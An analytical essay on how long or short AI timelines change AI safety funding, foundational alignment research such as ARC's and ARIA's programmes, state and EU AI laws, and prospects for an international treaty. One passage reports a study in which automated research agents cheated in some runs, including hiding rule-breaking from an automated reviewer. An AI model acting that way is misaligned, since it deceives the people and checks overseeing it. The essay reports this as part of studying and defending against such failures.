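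Other funders have similar holdings. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Having several funders protects the field less if they all own AI shares.

This wealth could shrink a lot if AI progresses slowly, which is when the field would have decades to spend it on training people and founding institutions. Investors may lose patience and share prices may crash, or newer companies may overtake today's leaders. If AI progresses quickly, the shares will probably be worth a great deal, but the field would struggle to spend so much well in time.

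A funder could reduce this risk by selling some AI shares and buying assets that depend less on AI arriving soon. Suppose a funder owns $10 billion of AI shares. If AI comes quickly, the shares triple in value while other investments grow by half. If it comes slowly, the shares lose 80% while other investments double. Keeping all the shares would leave the funder with $30 billion in the fast case and $2 billion in the slow one. Moving half the money into other investments would leave $22.5 billion and $11 billion, which is a quarter less in the fast case but more than five times as much in the slow one.

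Because of diminishing returns, the loss in the fast case matters less than it seems. If what the funder can achieve rises with the 0.3 power of money, as research does in Cook's model, selling half the shares reduces it by 8% in the fast case and increases it by 67% in the slow case. In this example, selling is worthwhile if the slow case carries more than about 22% of the total weight (probability times leverage).

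Holding AI shares still makes sense for someone who thinks the danger is greatest if AI comes quickly and who knows how to spend the money in time. Anthropic's employees and founders also can't sell most of their shares yet. In the meantime, charities can protect themselves by keeping reserves and looking for donors whose money comes from other industries. The head of one animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder after FTX collapsed.

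### How fast funders are spending now

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has decided to spend much faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, and that it expects to pass $1 billion for 2026. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, says the main reasons are that her own timelines have shortened and that a wave of new donations may be coming. She wants organisations to be large and experienced enough to use those donations, and because they need time to hire and plan, she thinks money now is worth more than money in two years.

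Her second reason also applies to multi-decade timelines, and Oehlsen thinks most of the work would be worth doing on those timelines too. An organisation that learns to manage fifty people by 2028 can train others for many years. Coefficient Giving has one team planning specifically for AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn, is not accelerating its giving. It expects to give $20–40 million in 2026, about the same as in 2025.

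More money doesn't remove the shortage of experienced people. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its own growth, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same point about donors who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. That piece is partly a recruitment advertisement, but the workload is heavy. The funder bulletin lists about 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, so each now accounts for about $14 million a year on average. Coefficient Giving has cut delays by requiring fewer approvals, and twelve days after a first conversation it agreed to give $10 million to a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety.

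With a multi-decade timeline, some grants are more urgent than others. Cook guesses that research done in 2027 would still have 58% of its value in 2045, but influence gained in 2027 would have only about 1%. A funder who expects full automation in the 2040s can therefore fund training and lasting research early, and wait until closer to then to spend much of the money meant for lobbying and company contacts. Some early influence does last, such as when an official keeps rising or a law stays in force.

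Such a funder should also care about how long each grant lasts. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both organisations are expanding quickly and will need new money before 2030. If AI shares have crashed by then, they may have to lay off the people they are now hiring. Spreading part of the money over five or six years would slow their growth at first, but let them keep more of their staff into the 2030s.

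## Does slow foundational alignment research become worth doing?

Most alignment researchers work on models that already exist. They train a model, test it, change something and test it again. They often learn within days whether an idea works, and many teams can try different ideas at once, but their results may not apply to later models.

Foundational alignment research is the search for a basic theory of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. A theorem about all goal-pursuing systems should hold however engineers build them. But it could take decades to find, and much of the work must be done in sequence. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that funders neglect such slow projects even when their forecasts are right. If they all expect AI within ten years, each funds the few projects that would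 help most by then, and a project that would help in thirty years gets no money instead of a small share.

### What the programmes are trying to build

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain, step by step, why a trained neural network behaves as it does. Researchers could then use the explanation to predict how the network would behave in situations that weren't in its training data, and train it to avoid bad behaviour. Ordinary testing is likely to miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

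ARC therefore treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem. Its researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity for a neural network, a method that works from the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well. They call this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes how they moved to simple networks with random weights to study it. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for such networks. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it works on.

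Paul Christiano, who has just returned to run ARC, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely right. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives that less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He thinks its next few years of work might cut the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

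More time would raise the 10% chance of success, but by Christiano's odds the chance would stay below 50% even if AI arrived very late, because ARC could work until 2050 and still fail if the second bet is wrong.

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 and is planned to last only about three and a half years, until late 2027. People first write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and a specification of acceptable behaviour, which might set an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI then searches for a proof, or another mathematical certificate, that the system meets the specification. The search can be extremely hard, but a small, trusted program can check the result with little computation.

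The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks for those guarantees. Faster AI progress changed that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he dropped a plan to fund a team to build specialised AI for the job because he expected ordinary models to have most of the needed abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann also reports that £18 million moved from specialised AI to the mathematical tools. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

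Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as one reason for favouring software, where results come sooner. Someone with a multi-decade timeline has less reason to switch to software. The decision not to build specialised AI looks right on any timeline, since there is no need to spend years building something that companies will soon sell.

Agent foundations is the most abstract of these programmes. Its researchers ask what it would mean for an agent to reason and choose well when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. For example, they ask how it should estimate the probability of a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to prove, and what would make it let people correct it or shut it down. This research has no natural end date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made it its main focus in 2013 but didn't stay committed to it.

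### Why MIRI turned to policy

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to new alignment projects that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research at about the same time.

MIRI formally changed its strategy later. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doom. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it now hoped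 for an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

AGI timelines mattered. Bourgon reports that in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52.

But a forecast of 2045 would have removed only part of the case for the change. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had given up on the 2017 projects because they no longer had enough hope in them, which is a judgement about how hard the problem is. Both also think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment. And the policy work was partly meant to give research the time it would need. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium to long term, an objection that gets stronger as timelines get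 longer.

### Making people smarter first

Benson-Tilsen reached a similar conclusion. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he spent seven years at MIRI before deciding that he wasn't smart enough to solve alignment, and that probably nobody was. He now works on human intelligence enhancement, mainly through reproductive technology that would let parents select or edit their future children's genes. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that people get only one attempt at aligning AGI. Because they can't learn by trial and error, they depend unusually heavily on theory and good ideas, which smarter people would supply.

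In an *FAQ* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says the technology would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within fifteen years, because the children need fifteen or twenty years to grow up. Even if the first of them were born in 2030, they would not turn 20 until 2050, and the LEAP panel's figures imply a roughly 40% chance that AGI will exist by then. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2045 would conclude that the children would probably grow up too late.

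He doesn't think enhancing adults would be much quicker without a very large project. Geneticists can learn which genes matter from people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on how to make an adult brain smarter, and each experiment could take months or years.

His numerical argument is about bringing the date of rescue forward. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, which puts the median under fourteen years away. If enhanced people would make the world safe in fifty years, and extra work now could bring that forward to forty, the gain is the chance that AGI arrives in between:

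0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%.

At 10% a year it is still about 1%. These are large gains for work that would nearly always finish too late to matter, but they depend on Benson-Tilsen's assumption that any AGI that arrives before the rescue is fatal. With the 15% existential risk that Metaculus forecasters gave for an arrival after 2060, the 5% gain shrinks to about 0.8 percentage points. It shrinks further if the enhanced generation fails to solve the problem, or if the extra work achieves less than a decade of acceleration.

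Enhancement could also do harm. Some of the new geniuses might build dangerous AI. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* warned that groups with the technology would see groups without it as inferior and treat them accordingly, as people have often done before. Benson-Tilsen answers that cheap access for everyone would blur the line between the groups, though he admits he hasn't investigated that risk in detail. Other critics objected to any return to eugenics. Even readers who accept his arithmetic have reason to treat enhancement as a small bet that AGI will arrive very late or be banned for a long time.

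### Which results would still matter in the 2040s

If AI arrives late, theorists have time to finish their work, but they also have to be working on the right problem. As with takeoff speed, much depends on why AI is late.

If transformative AI is late because each step takes more chips and money than people expect, the AI of 2045 will probably still be a large neural network, and ARC's methods would apply to it. Christiano expects this kind of continuity. He thinks the guess he published in 2016 about what transformative AI would look like describes the AI of 2026 well, and he suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be smaller still.

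If AI is late because a major idea is missing, as Benson-Tilsen believes, research on today's networks could lose most of its value. Agent foundations research is more likely to stay useful because it assumes little about how anyone builds the agent. But that generality also makes it hard for theorists who don't know the missing idea to tell which of their idealised problems a real system will face, so they may prove theorems that nobody uses. Safeguarded AI is less exposed to both risks. Its tools check what an AI produces, so they could also check the output of a new kind of AI, as long as people can model the system in question mathematically.

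Theoretical research also gets little feedback. MIRI took about three years to give up on its 2017 projects. If the field has until 2045, it has time for several failures of that length, provided that researchers recognise them. But without a working system to test against, they can go on believing in a bad approach for a long time. ARC has partly avoided this problem because it can check an estimate by running the network and counting. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Funders with long timelines should value early checks like this as much as funders with short timelines do, because the years saved can go to another attempt.

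### Whether AI will do the research first

All of this assumes that people will do the work. If AI does much of it, a programme that would take people fifteen years might take only a year or two.

The best evidence so far comes from work on faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten such faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. It then saw its score on three to five safety tests and tried again. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

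On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

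The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted one idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The scoring also penalized untested ideas heavily, since a method got zero if it failed to improve even one of the tests. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. A full 48-hour search by all five agents, at about $4 an hour each, costs less than $1,000, not counting the graphics chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

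AI has advanced at least as far in mathematics, which is closer to what theorists do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open questions. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came the same month. If ARC can state a conjecture precisely, it would be unwise to assume its own staff will be the ones to prove it. Christiano is already hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible.

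Both successes depended on clear criteria for an answer, set beforehand. Chen and colleagues had public tests for each fault, and mathematicians had agreed on an exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. Much of foundational alignment research is a search for the right problem statement, and no test yet exists for whether a definition of "intended goals" is good. Benson-Tilsen accordingly expects AI to help little with the most important kinds of research, where coding was never the bottleneck. The mathematical results make this view harder to believe than it was a year ago, but they don't settle the question.

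Researchers have tried to measure one part of this, the ability to judge ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers could discuss disagreements before finalising their scores, and the test used only judgements they were highly confident in. On the 92 resulting pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched their preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

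Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have been doing little better than chance. But Baig and colleagues tested empirical proposals, and the "right" answer was whichever proposal the experts preferred, whether or not the research would have worked. A model that made better choices than the experts could in principle score badly. The result is still a reason not to let models choose research directions yet.

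Weak judgement matters more when people can't check the work either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a failure that needs no sabotage by the AI. In this scenario, developers use one generation of AI to work out how to align the next. The research and the safety assessment look convincing but share an error that neither the people nor the AI notices, so the developers train the next generation, wrongly believing it is safe. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide rule-breaking from the automated reviewer. They could define cheating because they had written the rules, but would have struggled much more to spot a subtly wrong definition in a theory paper.

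### What people should do before AI takes over the work

To see how much an early start is worth, suppose a theory programme needs fifteen years of consecutive human work, and AI makes research ten times as fast from the start of 2035. The second column assumes that five of the fifteen years are work that AI can't speed up, such as deciding what the problem is and whether an answer solves it.

| Programme begins | AI speeds up everything | Five years' work can't be sped up |
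|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Finishes in autumn 2035 | Finishes in autumn 2035, if people do the slow part first |
| Start of 2035 | Finishes in mid-2036 | Finishes at the start of 2041 |

If AI speeds up everything, eight years of early work bring the result forward by only about ten months. If AI can't do part of the work, those eight years bring it forward by more than five years, but only if people spend them on that part. Starting with the routine proofs would lose much of that advantage.

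Even the programme begun in 2035 finishes before full automation in 2045, so with a slow takeoff, waiting for AI's help may do little harm. Starting early matters most if dangerous AI follows soon after automated research, whenever that happens. Christiano is planning for such a case. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that today's alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he expects that people would then have months or years to find a replacement in the middle of a crisis. AI would help, but people might not understand its solutions in an unfamiliar area fast enough to trust them. They would be much better placed if somebody had already worked through the problem.

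Stating problems precisely is therefore the part of foundational research that most deserves funding now. ARC's plan requires "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that measures how good a model's outputs are, and even a perfect explanation of a neural network wouldn't provide one. In Safeguarded AI, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, because machines can check everything else. If a specification leaves out an important harm, a system that causes that harm can still be validly proved safe.

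Learning to judge answers also takes time, and later funding can't make up for a late start. Researchers could now record their predictions about proposals, including theoretical ones, and check in five or ten years which ideas held up. Those results would test the judgement of both people and AI systems better than agreement with today's experts does. If researchers start in 2035, they won't have ten-year results until 2045.

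## Which laws and institutions are worth building slowly?

Governments need years to learn how to regulate an industry, but they can pass the law that starts the learning much more quickly. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, would go further than any of the three state laws. Since late 2023, Britain and the US have also had government institutes that test advanced models.

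The table shows how long each of these took, or should take, to start working. The last three columns show how many full years each would have been in operation by the start of 2028, 2035 and 2045 if nobody repeals it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start dates for the EU rules, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives those for the state laws.

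| Law or institution | Begun | Working | Time taken | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American AI institutes | Late 2023 | First joint published test, November 2024 | About 1 year | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| California SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Signature, July 2026 | January 2028 | 1 year 6 months | 0 | 7 | 17 |
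| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Outline, November 2026 | July 2028 at the earliest | At least 1 year 8 months | Not yet | 6 | 16 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| EU, high-risk AI inside products | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Not yet | 6 | 16 |

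The Illinois figure looks short partly because it leaves out the time spent drafting the bill. The date for the SAFE AI Act assumes that the president signs it in January 2027, which is very optimistic for a bill that its sponsors haven't yet introduced.

If transformative AI arrived at the start of 2028, people would have a little experience running the institutes and applying California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Illinois's auditors would be starting work that month. By 2035, everything in the table could be working, with six to ten years of experience.

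The EU has been slow to regulate AI, and it became slower in 2026. Its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason that companies still lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the final law set fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates were probably wise, since industry staff help write the standards and could otherwise have delayed the law by working slowly.

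Even the EU needed less than eight years. A state legislature that expected full automation in 2045 could pass something like SB 53 in 2040 and have it working by 2042. So the time it takes to get a law working is a weak reason to start now, and the better reason is what accumulates once the law is in force.

### What builds up over the years

Trained staff matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, as the American institute is now called, must test each advanced model before release. CAISI can't block a model, and developers may release it if the tests aren't finished by a deadline. The requirement therefore works only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to finish testing each model by the deadline.

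CAISI's position is insecure. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that CAISI began under an executive order in 2023, and that a draft federal bill would give it a basis in law and its own funding. A president can create an institute by executive order within months, but a later president can close it just as fast, so a good engineer with an offer from an AI company has little reason to plan a career at CAISI.

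Auditing also takes practice. Illinois's AI safety law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Few people have that expertise, and nobody yet knows which audit methods would catch a dangerous model. Finding out requires comparing what auditors reported with what later went wrong, which takes years.

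Companies can hire an auditor much faster than that. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, about three months after signing a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Establishing oversight of auditors can take decades, as it did in financial auditing. American listed companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but Congress created a public body to oversee the auditors only in 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed despite clean audits.

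Courts take time to settle what a law means. An Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a criminal used a model to attack a poorly protected hospital, lawyers could argue for years about whether the model's contribution was material. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act. There will be no case until somebody appears to break the law, and a case filed in 2029 might not get through the appeals until the early 2030s.

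Incident records also become more informative as they accumulate. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. If developers report four incidents a year and the true rate never changes, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 50% of the rate after one year (1 ÷ √4) and 12.5% after sixteen years and 64 incidents. The true rate will change as models do, so explanations of why incidents happened will stay useful longer than a count of them.

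Insurers need records of past incidents to set prices. If developers have to pay for the harm their models do, insurers can learn from past claims which precautions work and charge careless companies more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability suits the smaller disasters that most of the LEAP panel expects by 2050. It does little about an AI takeover, because no insurer could cover the loss and there might be no working courts afterwards.

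### How slow building can go wrong

Political attention may not last. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, and the legislature passed a narrower and milder bill, SB 53, a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills likewise failed, and those that passed largely wrote existing industry practice into law.

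A single event can create an opportunity to pass a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a federal bill. If supporters of regulation spend too long perfecting a bill at such a moment, they may lose the votes to pass it. A modest law passed in time gives officials something to enforce and improve, though it can also persuade the public that the problem has been solved.

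A later legislature can also discard the experience. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The politics have since shifted, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main federal bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

Industry capture is a slower danger. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor and decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. After seventeen years of redacted reports, officials might know mainly what the companies chose to show them.

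A later legislature could fix this, because the law requires developers to keep each full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after that. If the legislature gave officials access to those reports, they could check the early audits against the incidents that followed. That small amendment would improve the quality of audits more than adding another annual report would.

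### One audit law over twenty years

Rules tied to today's technology also go out of date. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois's audit requirement also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

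Two hypothetical states have audit laws that start in January 2028 with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. One state never changes the threshold, while the other reviews it every five years. In 2028, training a model at the threshold costs $100 million, and the model is just capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. Every two and a half years after that, the price of computation halves, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same ability.

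| Start of year | Cost of training with 10^26 operations | Operations needed to match the dangerous 2028 model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2033 | $25 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | $6.3 million |
| 2038 | $6.3 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $390,000 |
| 2043 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | $24,000 |
| 2048 | $390,000 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $1,500 |

The fixed law soon fails to cover some of the models it was meant for. By 2033 a developer can match the dangerous model with a quarter of the threshold compute, and by 2048 with 1/256 of it. The law also covers more and more companies it was never meant to regulate. By 2038 a bank with $500 million in revenue could cross the compute threshold by spending about $6 million to train a specialised model that nobody is worried about. If the revenue threshold is fixed too, inflation brings in still more companies.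 At 2.5% a year, $500 million in 2048 would be worth only about $305 million in 2028 money.

In the state with reviews, officials reset the threshold every five years to match the dangerous model, so it is never more than four times too high. That limit assumes slow progress in algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, the threshold would be nearly three times too high after one year and about 180 times too high after five. A five-year review is suitable if AI is progressing slowly, but a yearly review is safer when the pace is unknown.

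Reviewers also need the power to act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The legislature can ignore the advice. If lawmakers in the imaginary state ignored the first two reviews, the threshold would be 64 times too high by the third. To prevent this, the threshold could fall automatically unless they voted to keep it. That would also make capture harder, since companies would have to win a public vote to preserve a loophole instead of waiting.

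Lowering the threshold eventually stops helping, because no state can audit everyone with $1,500 to spend. The review therefore has to be able to replace the threshold with something else, such as a test of what a model can do or a limit based on how much a company spends on AI research. Once an ability is this cheap, officials also have to assume that anybody might have it and protect the public in other ways.

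### Resilience and adaptation buffers

A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and then spreads as costs fall. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that governments should plan for this spread from the start. She calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and thinks society should use it to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread for ever. If a leading model could help design a pathogen, for example, governments could use the buffer to get better at screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks.

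By the rough figures above, a buffer that ends when the cost of matching the model falls from $100 million to $1 million might last about eight years in the example, but only three and a half if algorithms improve at the pace Epoch AI estimated. A measure that takes as long as Illinois's audits would be ready in time in either case, but one that takes as long as the EU's high-risk rules would be ready only if the buffer lasts eight years. Theft or open release of the model could end the buffer at once.

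Each capability has its own buffer, so a government that expects full automation to take decades can still have urgent work to do. The buffer for Mythos-level hacking began in spring 2026, and expecting full automation in the 2040s doesn't lengthen it.

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for preparation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them. Since nobody knows how AI will develop, they favour policies that help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers,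 partly because it would concentrate power and leave society relying on a handful of companies.

Some of their programme does depend on their forecast. They also favour competition and open models, though they accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Resilience works best against disasters that people can survive and learn from, so it offers less protection against an AI takeover, which people might not get a chance to recover from.

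People who expect long timelines still agree on a lot with people who expect short ones. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are useful, and that governments need to be able to follow what AI developers are doing. Staff and incident records are safer to invest in than licensing rules or subsidies for open models, because people on both sides of the timelines debate already want them.

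### The case that slow processes will be too late

Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, argued in a 2022 essay that the right strategy depends heavily on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. If it arrives before 2030, he thought people should focus on the few companies likely to build it and on senior researchers who can help immediately. He also thought they should accept riskier projects, because there would be no time to wait for safer ones to work. If it arrives later, he favoured building up the field generally, supporting AI safety in China and working with national governments.

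Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. By strong measures, he meant something like forcing companies to isolate their best models from outside networks during training. He was less sure about standards and audits. They take a long time to develop, so they are better suited to AGI arriving late, but by then China might be in the lead and Western rules might have little influence there.

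Some readers replied that Campos had drawn too sharp a line between companies and governments, since companies seldom accept expensive restrictions unless a powerful government requires them. Events since then partly support both sides. Three large US states have passed laws in less than a year, and the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the state laws mostly require disclosure, which falls far short of Campos's standard for a strong measure.

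People who expect AI within a few years think the SAFE AI Act, like older proposals, is too slow. Hashim calls time its biggest problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If AI companies are now improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, it will come before Illinois's first audit.

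This is a good reason not to rely on slow measures alone, but the SAFE AI Act also has a fast one. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt to a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. To use that power well, the Secretary would need people who can tell which models are dangerous, and in the first months they would have to come from CAISI's existing staff. Hiring and keeping such people is therefore worthwhile on any timeline. After 18 months, CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

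People with short and long timelines compete for lawmakers' time more than for money. Someone who expects AI in 2028 should use their influence to secure the emergency power, and would be right not to trade it for anything else in the bill. Someone who expects it in the 2040s should care more about access to full audit reports and regular reviews of the definitions. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises that the proposal "is built to adapt as the technology changes". The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, so people with long timelines could ask them now to add dates to that promise, without delaying the emergency power.

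## Does more time make an international agreement on AI easier or harder?

More time makes an international agreement on AI easier to reach but harder to enforce. A state legislature can get an AI law working in a year or two, while treaties that send inspectors into other countries have usually taken about a decade or more. This suggests that such a treaty is feasible only if timelines are long. Enforcement gets harder because inspectors would spend much of their time tracking chips, and developers need fewer chips each year to build a system of a given ability.

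### How long earlier treaties took

The table shows how long four agreements took to get from a serious proposal to working checks. The starting dates are partly a judgment call, since people had usually suggested the idea earlier.

| Agreement | Proposal | Opened for signature | Checks working | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | President Eisenhower's UN speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | First inspection, 1962 | 8–9 years |
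| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, 1958 | July 1968 | First full inspection agreement, 1972 | About 13 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | January 1993 | First inspections, June 1997 | About 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Nordic proposal, 1983 | September 1987 | In force, January 1989 | About 6 years |

If an AI treaty proposed in January 2027 moved at one of these four speeds, it would have working checks between 2033 and 2044. That would be soon enough if full automation came in 2045, but too late if it came in 2030.

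The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency because nuclear technology, like AI, is both useful and dangerous. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to make sure they aren't diverting material to weapons. An AI agency could offer access to chips on similar terms. But a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1957, while the computation needed for a given AI system keeps falling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds that computing power is much more dual-use than nuclear material, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

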